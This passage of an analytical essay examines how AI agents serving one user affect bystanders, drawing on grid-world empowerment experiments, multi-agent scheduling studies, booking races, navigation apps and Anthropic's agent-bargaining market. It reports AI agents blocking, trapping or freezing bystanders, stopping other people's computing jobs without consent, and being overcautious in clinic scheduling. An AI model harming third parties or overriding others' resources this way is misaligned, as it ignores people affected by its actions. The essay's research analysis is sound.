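The theorem is mostly arithmetic, since losses that exceed any possible offsetting gains must produce a net loss. It would be more interesting to show that an assistant trained to help one person tends to choose moves that cause such losses, but the theorem assumes this by assuming that η is large. It also assumes a bound on the offsetting gains. Finding that bound would generally require running the environment, and then one could measure D directly.

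Adding up the losses can also count the same lost control several times, because the paper defines the loss from a move to include its effects on all later steps. If an assistant holds a door shut for ten steps, the loss from the first step already includes the losses from the other nine. The inequality still holds because ε has to cover the excess, but ε may then be large, and the theorem will seldom give a conclusive answer.

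The appendix gives more guidance on where to look. It describes a bottleneck closure, in which the assistant closes a passage and the bystander can then reach strictly fewer states, and so has less empowerment, than if the passage had stayed open. If the closure also benefits the user, it is called a local tradeoff action. Narrow passages are easy to recognise in advance in a building, and perhaps in a booking system too. The office's large room is such a passage for anyone who has to invite a client.

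### What happened in the grids

The test environments are small floor plans on a grid, with walls, boxes and goals. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and neither's reward depends on the other's. If they share a goal, both can stand on it at once. Neither can move a box, and they cannot walk through each other. The assistant does not know either person's goal and learns by trial and error to maximise the user's empowerment.

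In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues built four such layouts by hand. In one, the assistant can push and pull the boxes next to it. The user starts out stuck in a corner, and the bystander needs to get through a hallway. The assistant helps the user by pushing a box aside, but the box blocks the hallway and the assistant never pulls it back. According to the paper, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way, which would not have harmed the bystander. The objective gave the assistant no reason to prefer that move.

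An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much. A third assistant, which had no body and could move any box on the grid, also disempowered the bystander. The fourth could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did this increasingly often during training, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. This is probably because a moving bystander gets in the user's way and makes the results of the user's moves less predictable. When she can't move, the user's actions determine more of what happens.

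These were showcases, and the paper acknowledges that disempowerment does not occur in every layout. Varying the positions of the key and the goal in the first showcase gave 110 versions, and disempowerment occurred in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box across. But the walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in all 110 versions, so this shows only that the result did not depend much on what the two people wanted.

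The revised version tests 400 generated grids of 5 by 5 squares, with four levels of assistant capability and two objectives. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the combination of capability and objective. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) quotes a range of 27 to 56 per cent for assistants that maximise the user's empowerment.

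Each percentage is a share of grids, so a grid in which the bystander loses a little control counts as much as one in which she loses nearly all of it. The program that generates the layouts also puts the user where boxes can trap her, places boxes beside her, and discards any layout in which the bystander cannot reach her goal. Every layout therefore gives the assistant a problem to fix and the bystander some control to lose. This is a reasonable way to look for a mechanism, but it provides little evidence of how often the mechanism would operate in a home or an office.

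Bystanders lost control in four ways. Sometimes a box or an assistant with a body occupied the goal square and shut the bystander out, since people can't walk through either. Sometimes the assistant narrowed a passage she needed, as in the hallway. It could also leave her trapped, since letting her out did nothing for the user. Where it had the power to freeze her, it did so. Only the freezing looks like an attack. The other three are closer to what the manager's agent does in the office, where it takes things, doesn't release them and has no reason to check on anybody else.

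More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Some abilities that make an assistant more useful also make it less likely to get in a bystander's way. An assistant that can pull as well as push can undo its own mistakes, although nothing requires it to, and one without a body can't get stuck in a doorway. An assistant with more moves available may also have more ways to free the user without blocking the hallway. The ability to freeze people has no such benefit for the bystander. The effect on bystanders therefore depends on which ability a designer adds, and ranking agents from weak to strong would be a poor way to predict it.

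The way the experiment estimates empowerment also affects what it can detect. Over a three-step horizon, the published algorithm tries each possible first move, has everyone move at random for the remaining two steps, and records where the person ends up. On an open floor without walls, someone who can plan all three moves in four directions can choose among 16 final squares, or 4 bits. The algorithm's estimate is only about 0.62 bits, because it counts only the first move as her choice, and the two random steps make that move's effect on her final position less certain. The estimate also depends only on her position, so a box covering her goal counts as the loss of one square, the same as any other.

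When control is measured over a three-step horizon, a bystander whom the assistant freezes for four steps has none, so freezing shows up as a very large loss. A passage that closes ten steps away from her doesn't affect the measure until she gets near it. The office calendar opens two weeks ahead, and almost all of what the colleagues lose is the ability to plan.

The simulated people follow a fixed rule that takes them along the shortest path to their goals. If a person's position fully determines her next move, her actions from that position don't vary, so the mutual information between her actions and the later state is zero under her real behaviour. The estimate avoids this by using random moves to represent what she could do. This suits a measure of potential, but the result no longer describes how she behaves.

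These people also don't adapt as colleagues would. A real bystander could ask the user to stop the assistant, agree to take turns in the hallway, or go home. Asking or taking turns would reduce her loss, but going home might make it permanent if she stopped trying to use the hallway even after it reopened.

### Counting the bystander as well

Yang and colleagues also tested a fix. They gave the assistant a new objective, *joint empowerment*, which is the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. They had expected it to fall short. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased her empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the other 48 per cent.

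Across the 106 layouts, the user earned significantly less reward under joint empowerment than with an assistant devoted to her alone, while the bystander earned significantly more. She may still be better off than with no competent help. In a layout that the paper illustrates, joint empowerment left both people with more empowerment and more reward than a random assistant did. An assistant in these grids can therefore increase one person's control without reducing the other's, whereas Steiner's account treats freedom as a fixed stock. But the user of a commercial product will compare it with a rival that works only for her, not with a random assistant.

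*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats the general problem of one assistant acting for several people, called principals. It combines their benefits in a weighted sum. A bystander has a weight of zero, and joint empowerment raises it to one, the same as the user's. This change is drastic, because in the office it would give the manager one fortieth of the say over an agent she set up for herself. A smaller weight for bystanders would leave her more say, but whatever the weights, the assistant could still take a little control from one person if others gained more in total. Preventing that would require a limit on the bystander's loss.

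Joint empowerment also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider a serious obstacle when there are many bystanders. On a grid, each bystander can step in one of four directions, but the manager's agent can't see that one of her colleagues has a client who only travels on Tuesdays.

### Control over the wrong things

A bystander's empowerment, measured in bits, can stay the same while she loses the ability to reach any of her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with one person and an assistant that can set up her surroundings in two ways. In the first, she has seven switches she can flip, but she can't reach any of the four goals she might have. In the second, the switches do nothing and she can reach whichever goal she pursues. With working switches she has eight choices at each step, counting the choice to leave them alone.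 Over three steps this allows 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, which is 9 bits. The second arrangement allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment will choose the first.

The example undermines the argument for raising empowerment without knowing a person's goals. That argument depends on the assumption that she might want anything, which would make more control always likely to be useful. But real people want a few particular things. With enough worthless switches, the gap between the two scores can grow without limit.

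Measuring control in bits, by counting options, can also understate or overstate a bystander's loss. Suppose an agent takes the last morning appointment at a clinic, and another patient can only get there in the mornings. Her measured loss might be a tiny fraction of a bit because two hundred afternoon slots remain open over the coming months. An agent that cancels a dozen settings nobody used would appear to do serious harm. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could attain, which avoids both errors but requires a list of possible goals.

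Simpler measures of reachability have the same problem and a second one. One objective in the first version of Yang and colleagues' paper, taken from work by Franzmeyer and colleagues, counts the states a person can reach within a given number of steps. This count is easier to compute than mutual information, but it includes every state she might end up in, whoever puts her there, so it would give the maximum score to the calendar that assigns rooms at random. As Yang and colleagues note, it assumes that only her own actions affect where she ends up, which is false when a second person is present. They also trained assistants on this count, on a related entropy measure and on a measure of how widely the user's final positions vary. In all four hand-built layouts, these assistants disempowered the bystander too.

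Methods from research on side effects instead penalise an AI system for what it does to its surroundings while pursuing its goal. Yang and colleagues consider a method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2020) the closest to their own work. In that method, the system takes account of the reward that a future agent could earn in the same environment. This protects a kind of third party, but the future agent arrives later, so it and the system never need the hallway at the same time.

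A penalty for irreversible changes would not apply in the hallway example, because the assistant can pull the box back. But the bystander can't move the box herself, so she stays shut in until the assistant returns. Reversibility has to mean that the person affected can reverse the change. By that standard, the reservations made by the manager's agent are not reversible, because her colleagues can't cancel them, even though the agent can do so instantly.

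A strict enough penalty would catch such cases, but it might also prevent the assistant from doing much for anyone. Yang and colleagues draw this lesson from their push-only assistant, which mainly became less useful to its user when it had fewer powers. The comparison is not exact, because a penalty can target harmful moves in particular, whereas an assistant that cannot pull loses a means of repair.

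### Several people, each with an agent

All the experiments so far involve a single assistant. If bystanders have assistants too, the losses might multiply, or each person might regain through her own assistant what she loses to the others. Research on assistants and third parties doesn't focus on bystanders. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how assistants built for one person affect others, counts 56 cases of co-users and collaborators and 41 of people who received messages or actions through somebody else's assistant. Its 15 cases of "sensing-mediated" involvement don't separate people whom an assistant's sensors picked up from people exposed to what it did.

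*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) computes empowerment for many agents at once. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future, and everyone else's actions as interference with that signal. The agents are pendulums and simulated birds, and they have no users, so the results apply to people only by analogy.

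Two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon are each controlled to increase their own empowerment. When one is much stronger, it swings up, stays upright and holds the weaker one down. When their strengths are similar, both can get upright, although each generally has less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would. If this carried over to personal agents, equally capable agents would protect bystanders better than unequal ones, but the owner of the more capable agent could lose some empowerment if the agents were made equal.

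In a standard model of flocking, 125 birds align with their neighbours until they all fly the same way, and the average bird's empowerment falls steadily as they do. When each bird maximises its own empowerment instead, the flock never agrees on a direction and splits into two streams that fly past each other. A town that settles on one rule for its hall likewise limits what each resident can bring about alone, so a fall in individual empowerment can't by itself show that a group governs itself less. In a further test, 99 birds worked to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose because the others gave up their own freedom of direction.

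Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, come closer to personal agents. They ran current language models through 77 scenarios in which several people share a budget, a calendar, a group order or a queue for publishing code. In the main condition, each person has their own agent, and the agents can message one another. Each person is therefore both a user of one agent and a bystander to the others. The study compares this arrangement with a single coordinating agent that serves the whole group. It measures how well people's requests are met, not their empowerment.

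In the personal-assistant scenarios, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people place a shared food order or make a joint booking, and one person has a particular request, such as getting only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams of separate agents did. In 65 to 77 per cent of the team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent edited the order in a way that contradicted that request.

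The main cause seems to have been that agents checked out before reading their messages. In at least 94 per cent of completed runs, her request had been sent to the agent that placed the group's dinner order, but that agent had it in view at checkout in only 47 to 67 per cent. When the request was in view, the agent honoured it in 56 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it was not. Paliskara and colleagues then changed the platform so that no agent could check out with unread messages, and reran the runs that had failed. With Claude Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the change. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent.

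Agents can also be too considerate towards third parties. In the clinic scenarios the calendar is full, so an urgent patient's agent has to move someone else's routine appointment to another time. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient on a later day instead, which left the routine appointment in place but made the urgent patient miss her deadline.

In the scenarios where researchers share an overnight computing budget, agents built on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs about four to seven times per run without the consent of those people's agents. Agents built on Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run on average, and those built on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without them, presumably because the budget went to more valuable work. But when a stranger's agent stops a researcher's job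 overnight, she loses control over it even if the group as a whole gets more done.

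## Competition for scarce places, times and routes

People who share an office calendar or a group dinner order know one another, and their agents can exchange messages. Most people who want the same restaurant table on a Friday have never met, so each person's agent just tries to book it first. A small example with round numbers shows what happens.

### A hundred people and twenty tables

Suppose a restaurant releases its twenty Friday tables at midnight, and a hundred people want one each. They are all equally quick, so each has a 20 per cent chance. Then ten of them get agents that are always quicker than a person. Those ten are certain of a table, and the other ninety each have about an 11 per cent chance of getting one of the remaining ten. If thirty people have agents, they compete among themselves for all twenty tables, so each has a chance of about 67 per cent and the seventy people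 without agents get nothing. Once all hundred have agents, everyone is back at 20 per cent and also has to pay whatever the agents cost.

| People with agents | Chance for a user | Chance for anyone else | Gain to the next person who gets an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | 80 points |
| 10 | 100% | 11% | 89 points |
| 30 | 67% | 0% | 65 points |
| 99 | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 100 | 20% | – | – |

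Hardly anyone would notice the first agent. Its user's chance of getting a table rises from 20 to 100 per cent, while the other 99 people's chances each fall to about 19.2 per cent. Their losses total 80 percentage points, exactly what the user gained, because there are still only twenty tables. Steiner's claim that one person's gain is always somebody else's loss fits this case well. By the time the losses are obvious, so many people have agents that those who miss out can't tell whose agent took their table.

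The last column shows why people keep adopting agents. The gain is largest for the twentieth person to get one, whose chance rises from about 1 per cent to certainty. It shrinks after that, but even the last person without an agent can go from no chance to 20 per cent by getting one.

Suppose a table is worth $50 to each person and an agent costs $2 per attempt. Without agents, each person's chance of a table is worth $10. If all hundred people use agents, that chance is worth $8 after costs, and together they pay $200 a night to compete for the same twenty tables. They would all be better off if they gave up their agents, but anyone who secretly kept one would be sure of a table, so an agreement among diners would be hard to maintain. The restaurant could end the race more easily by collecting requests for an hour and drawing names, as long as it could stop people from entering twice.

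### Positional goods and the pressure to adopt

The economist Fred Hirsch described this kind of competition in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A *positional good* is something whose value to a person depends on having more of it than others, or having it sooner. Hirsch compared the pursuit of such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. In the restaurant example, the agent's speed is a positional good because it gives the first ten users a large advantage that disappears once a hundred people have it.

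But much of what an agent does for its user doesn't put anyone else at a disadvantage. It can remember a nut allergy, or find another restaurant that has space. If enough agents sent their users to half-empty restaurants, fewer people would compete for the twenty tables, and people without agents would have a better chance of getting one.

The example also makes the situation before agents look fairer than it usually is, because people are not equally quick at midnight. A nurse on a night shift may have had no chance, so she gains if everyone has an equally good agent, even though the average chance stays at 20 per cent. If some agents are better than others, the people who have them get a better chance than everyone else.

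People can refuse to use an AI agent, but refusing puts them at a greater disadvantage as more people adopt them. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma for people who face increasingly complicated choices. Without AI help, they may become ineffective and lose faith in their own agency, particularly if they routinely compete with people who use it. But they may lose autonomy if they accept the help, because the priorities that direct their lives come less and less from themselves.

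Koralus presents this as a philosophical argument and doesn't measure either effect. But the example of the hundred diners suggests how other people's choices can push someone into the dilemma. A person who would have managed well alone now has to choose between losing agency and delegating something she preferred to do herself. This is a minor annoyance when she wants a restaurant table, but it would be much more serious if she could no longer rent a flat without letting an agent write to landlords in her name.

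### When agents apply for everything

An agent can also crowd people out by submitting more applications than they can by hand. Suppose 400 people are looking for a flat and 40 flats are available. Each person has time to apply for five, so each landlord receives about 50 applications, and each applicant has roughly a one in ten chance of getting a flat. Then agents make applying effortless, and everyone applies for all 40. The overall chance is still one in ten, but each landlord now has 400 applications to read. Anyone who still applied for only five flats by hand would have about a one in eighty chance.

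The landlords lose information as well. An application that took an evening to prepare showed that the applicant wanted that particular flat, whereas an agent's application shows only that the flat met some criteria. Landlords may respond by charging a fee, screening applications automatically or reading only the first fifty. The last of these would again favour the fastest applicants.

In the worst case, too many requests can stop a sale before some people have a chance to buy. According to Claims Journal (2025), billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed Ticketmaster's website during its 2022 sale of tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, and the company cancelled a planned sale to the general public. It is unclear how much of the disruption bots caused, since people also sent requests.

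### How agents could leave most people better off

So far every table has been worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that each diner celebrates something once every five weeks, with twenty of the hundred celebrating on any given Friday. A table is worth $100 to a diner who is celebrating and $10 to anyone else. If the restaurant draws names at random, each diner can expect a table once every five weeks. Only one in five of those tables will fall in a week when the diner is celebrating, so a table is worth 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $10 = $28 on average.

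Now suppose the agents truthfully report which week each person most wants a table, and the restaurant assigns tables accordingly. Each person still gets one table every five weeks, but it is always the one worth $100 to her. Everyone is better off, even though the number of tables hasn't changed.

But an agent whose only aim is to get its user a table will report a celebration every week. If all the agents do this, the restaurant is back to drawing names. It could allow each person one priority request every five weeks, so that anyone who exaggerates now loses a chance at a table later. Charging for tables would also discourage exaggeration, but people's offers would then depend partly on their wealth. Someone with little money may want a table badly and still offer less than someone with plenty.

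People also have to take turns. If the same twenty people had the strongest claim every Friday, the other eighty would never eat there, and "most people" would be worse off even if the total value rose. The restaurant would also have to let people without agents state their needs, perhaps by telephone, or the scheme would exclude them just as the race did.

Swaps depend less on honesty. If a diner with a table at six wants one at nine, and another diner wants the reverse, they can exchange tables without taking one from anybody else. The two would seldom find each other on their own, but their agents could do it in seconds. For this to work, the restaurant has to allow transfers and stop agents from booking extra tables to trade, which would leave fewer tables for everyone else.

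### Navigation apps in residential streets

Navigation apps did part of a personal agent's job long before such agents existed. Each app looks for the best route for one driver, and the people who live along that route have no part in the choice.

Leonia, New Jersey, has about 9,200 residents and lies a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, which leads into New York. Drivers had used the town as a detour for decades, but according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), apps such as Waze began sending thousands of cars a day through it. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Jersey town closes streets to reduce traffic congestion due to apps* reported that police often found more than 2,000 vehicles coming from just one of the three nearby motorway exits. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) quotes the mayor's figures for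 Fort Lee Road, where traffic rose from 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017. Engineers design that type of street for fewer than 6,300 vehicles a day.

In January 2018 Leonia closed 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours, with a $200 penalty. The closures hurt local businesses by making them harder for customers to reach, and a woman from a nearby city sued. In August a court declared the ordinances void because they affected a state road and the state's transportation department had not approved them (Bariso, 2018, *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). The council passed revised ordinances in September. Leonia had made its decision by its own procedure, but it couldn't put the decision into effect without the state's approval.

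It is hard to establish how much of this traffic the apps caused. Near Los Angeles, Cabannes found that the flow of cars leaving the I-210 motorway at one exit tripled between 2014 and 2017. Between 2014 and 2015, travel times rose by 20 per cent on side routes but stayed about the same on the motorway. He considers apps the likely cause of the increase at the exit. But in Fremont, also in California, residents complained of the same problem while nearby Silicon Valley added 152,000 jobs and only 28,000 homes, which would have filled the roads even without the apps. To separate the two causes, researchers would need records of individual journeys, which the app companies hold.

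Simulations of the I-210 show the same pattern as the hundred diners. In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) modelled the motorway and two parallel roads. With no apps, most drivers stayed on a slow motorway while the side roads were quick. As more drivers used apps, the travel times converged, becoming equal when about 17 per cent of drivers had one. Above that share, an app could no longer find its user a faster route, but the extra cars stayed on the side roads.

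These apps can still make traffic as a whole more efficient. In a game-theoretic study by Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), app users reduced the total distance that vehicles drove across a Los Angeles network but sharply increased traffic on small roads. So drivers as a group can benefit while residents lose. Pricing may limit the inefficiency that selfish travel choices cause. *The Design and Analysis of a Mobility Game* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) presents a model with a pricing mechanism, in which this inefficiency stays fairly low as the number of travellers grows. Charging drivers doesn't compensate residents, though, unless somebody passes the money on to them.

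Navigation apps most resemble personal agents in how they reduce effort. Leonia's streets were always open, but few enough drivers knew the shortcut that the town could cope, until apps made it available to everyone. A driver taking the shortcut still has to be in the car and is delayed by the traffic she adds to, while an agent's spare bookings take none of its user's time. Those bookings are easier to undo, though, because a restaurant can cancel them, while Leonia couldn't easily remove a street from the apps' maps.

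### When better information slows everyone down

Agents competing for the twenty tables only redistribute a fixed supply, but on roads, better information can increase total travel time. In Braess' paradox, a new road lengthens everyone's journey because of how drivers respond to it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, proved that the same can happen when some drivers learn about an existing road.

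One of their examples uses abstract costs. Here the roads have invented names, traffic is measured in thousands of cars, and each unit of cost equals ten minutes. Drivers can take the highway all the way, or they can take the bridge or the lane for the first half of the trip and then Mill Road or the ring road for the second.

| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Highway | 10 minutes per thousand cars |
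| Bridge (first half) | 5 minutes per thousand cars |
| Lane (first half) | 7.5 minutes, plus 10 per thousand cars |
| Mill Road (second half) | 13⅓ minutes per thousand cars |
| Ring road (second half) | 20 minutes, however many cars |

There are 3,250 commuters, who know the highway, the lane and Mill Road, and 1,000 locals, who know the highway, the bridge and the ring road. At first, every trip takes 25 minutes. Of the commuters, 2,500 take the highway and the other 750 take the lane (15 minutes) and Mill Road (10 minutes). The locals take the bridge (5 minutes) and the ring road (20 minutes). Nobody can save time by switching to another route they know.

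Then an app tells the commuters about the bridge, and they stop using the lane because the bridge is quicker. Traffic settles with 1,500 of them taking the bridge and Mill Road. The bridge now takes 7.5 minutes and Mill Road 20, for a total of 27.5. The bridge has become too slow for the locals, who all move to the highway and join the 1,750 commuters still there. With 2,750 cars, the highway also takes 27.5 minutes. Again nobody can save time by switching, but all 4,250 drivers, the newly informed commuters as well as the locals, now spend two and a half minutes longer on the road.

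Acemoglu and colleagues worked out when this can't happen. Drivers who gain information are never worse off if the network is a chain of sections and, within each section, every route has at least one stretch of road that no other route uses. The example doesn't meet this condition because every part of the route by bridge and Mill Road also belongs to some other route. Few real road networks meet it, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out. For networks that don't meet the condition, they prove only that at least one set of travel times produces the paradox, and they don't estimate how often real roads have such travel times.

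Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated drivers who use information like that from modern apps and found that the original paradox still occurred. Cabannes found that as more drivers on a Braess network used apps, everybody's journey got shorter under one set of conditions and longer under another.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect their results to apply wherever people share congested resources on a network. A journey that needs a flight, a ferry and a hotel resembles a road network in that travellers with different destinations may compete for the same ferry. If agents found the ferry for one group of travellers, another group might have to go back to a crowded alternative. The results probably don't apply to a single restaurant booking, since a table at one restaurant isn't part of the route to a table at another. Nobody appears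 to have tested any of this for bookings.

### Ticket and reservation bots

Ticket-buying bots are the closest parallel to the race for twenty tables. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket reseller. According to the complaint, as reported in TheWrap's *Feds Sue Maryland Ticket Reseller Over Price-Gouging Scheme for Taylor Swift*, the company bought nearly 380,000 tickets in about a year for $57 million and resold them for about $64 million. It allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per buyer.

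That is an average of fewer than six tickets per account, so no single account may have exceeded the limit. The complaint depends on treating the 49 accounts as one buyer. According to Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations*, the company replied that the FTC had wrongly applied the limit to a whole company, and that this interpretation would mean many ordinary consumers are breaking the law.

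The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, as the FTC quotes it, makes it illegal to get around technical measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules about the order of buying. The government has rarely used it. Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (2025) described that suit as only the second enforcement in nine years. The FTC has also accused Ticketmaster of letting brokers exceed its limits. According to the complaint, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics*, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets.

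A personal agent that buys two tickets so its user can attend a concert stays within the limit and resells nothing. The wording of the act does not seem to cover such agents, even if a hundred thousand of them buy in the first second of a sale, provided that they all wait in the seller's online queue. An agent that skipped the queue might break the law, because the act also protects the order in which people buy. But it makes little difference to a fan without an agent whether a broker or another fan's agent took the seat, except that the broker may offer to sell it to her.

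The BOTS Act doesn't cover restaurants. Bots booked tables that resellers then offered for as much as $1,000, not including the meal, according to Bloomberg's *NY Black Market for Hot Restaurant Reservations Shut Down by Law* (2024). New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act took effect on 17 February 2025. It bans websites and apps from listing or selling reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant, but doesn't ban reservation sales altogether, according to Weiss (2025), a lawyer who writes about the food and drink business. Penalties of up to $1,000 per violation accrue daily, according to Newsday's *New York State moves against services that scalp restaurant reservations*.

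As Weiss describes the law, it appears not to cover an agent that books a free table for its own user, since the agent neither lists nor sells anything. According to Newsday's broader summary, booking services need consent before they market *or make* reservations. If that is correct, a provider whose agents book tables might need every restaurant's permission.

Libertarian Guide's *Restaurant Reservation Markets Are Good. Outlawing Them Is Not* objects that a ban on resale creates no new tables and only changes who gets them. This is true, but the bots don't create new tables either. The argument for resale is that a high price directs a table to someone who wants it very much, which a race at midnight doesn't do. But the buyer must also be able to pay $1,000, and the reseller keeps the money instead of the restaurant. The law's sponsor also complained about last-minute cancellations and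 no-shows. Personal agents could cause these without any resale, by booking several restaurants for the same evening and letting the user choose just before dinner. A deposit would discourage this, but it would deter rich users less than poor ones.

### How much agents compete for bookings so far

General-purpose agents are not yet as fast as the example assumes, and in one test a person with a search engine would have beaten two of them to a scarce seat. Shortly after United Airlines announced that it was blocking AI agents from booking flights, a writer for the travel magazine AFAR tried several ways to find a flight. Google's Gemini agent took 21 minutes to find one for $767. Meta's Muse took three minutes to find one for $138 less. Google's conversational search found the same cheaper fare in under ten seconds, though the writer would still have had to book it.

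Agents' advantage at present probably comes from repeated checking. An agent can look for a cancelled table all night or check a fare every hour, which few people would do by hand. AFAR mentions industry reports that automated searches can make seats unavailable to other passengers, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

AFAR also cites two surveys that suggest adoption has far to go. In a 2026 survey of more than 100,000 passengers by the International Air Transport Association, nearly half had used AI to plan trips and look for flights. But in a survey by the research company Skift, only 2 per cent of leisure travellers were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket for them, and the share who actually do so may differ. If two of the hundred diners, the same share, had agents that always won, the chance for each of the other 98 would fall from 20 per cent to about 18.4.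 A loss that small would be almost impossible to see in a restaurant's bookings.

Separate counts of agents and people are harder to find for job applications and public services, where losing a place can matter far more. An employer or benefits office often receives only a completed form, which may look the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

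## Bargaining between agents of unequal quality

The diners in the restaurant example compete for tables at a price the restaurant has already set. When two people bargain, both usually get something they want, and their agents compete over the terms. Suppose someone selling a lamp would accept $10 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $30. Any price in between makes both of them better off, and their gains add up to $20. At $20 each gains $10, while at $26 the seller gains $16 and the buyer gains $4.

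The price depends partly on how well each side bargains. A seller's agent can ask for $40 and come down slowly, so that $26 looks like a concession. It can get the buyer's agent to reveal that the buyer would pay up to $30. It can find a second buyer who would pay $24, and then the first buyer has to beat $24 however well her agent bargains. But if the seller's agent refuses to go below $32, there is no sale.

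The buyer is a bystander to the seller's agent, but unlike the colleagues who lost a meeting room, she can walk away. The most she can lose is therefore the gain she hoped to make. If she has her own agent, this protection depends on that agent staying within her limit.

### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, the company set up a market like a classified-ads site for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting their users.

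Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, and the participants didn't know which. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for the same snowboard the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

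The table compares the two models. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
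| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

These price differences are sizable relative to the median item price of $12. In the real market each person took part in 5.4 deals on average, so at roughly $2.57 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost its user about $14 in a week. The differences varied a lot between items. One employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

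The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their purchases and sales higher in the Opus market and 11 in the Haiku market. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off.

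This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the fairness scale runs between favoring the buyer and favoring the seller, Haiku's low prices as a seller and high prices as a buyer would pull the average in opposite directions and leave it near 4 even if people noticed both. The 17 to 11 split in the ranking has a p-value of 0.345, and with only 28 people it would have had to reach 20 to 8 to be significant. A real but modest preference for Opus could easily have produced the split observed. People were also ranking whole sets of purchases and sales, so someone might reasonably prefer the set with the book she wanted even if she paid $3 more for it.

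The real market used only Opus, so nobody handed over an item or paid money under a deal Haiku had negotiated, and participants had less reason to care about a bad deal. But they saw the results of all four markets before they answered, which ordinary users never could, and this should have made the differences easier to notice.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less either.

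The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and would see one another again at work, and they were bargaining over ping-pong balls and used bikes, so they had less reason to press an advantage than a car dealer does. Anthropic also ran the study and sells both models, so it gains if people decide a stronger agent is worth paying for.

### What users bring to the bargain

Other evidence suggests that the user can matter as much as the model. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra asked each participant to write instructions for both a buying agent and a selling agent in negotiations over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they were bargaining over $4,000. Participants could test their instructions in simulation as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on how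 much of the $4,000 their agents won.

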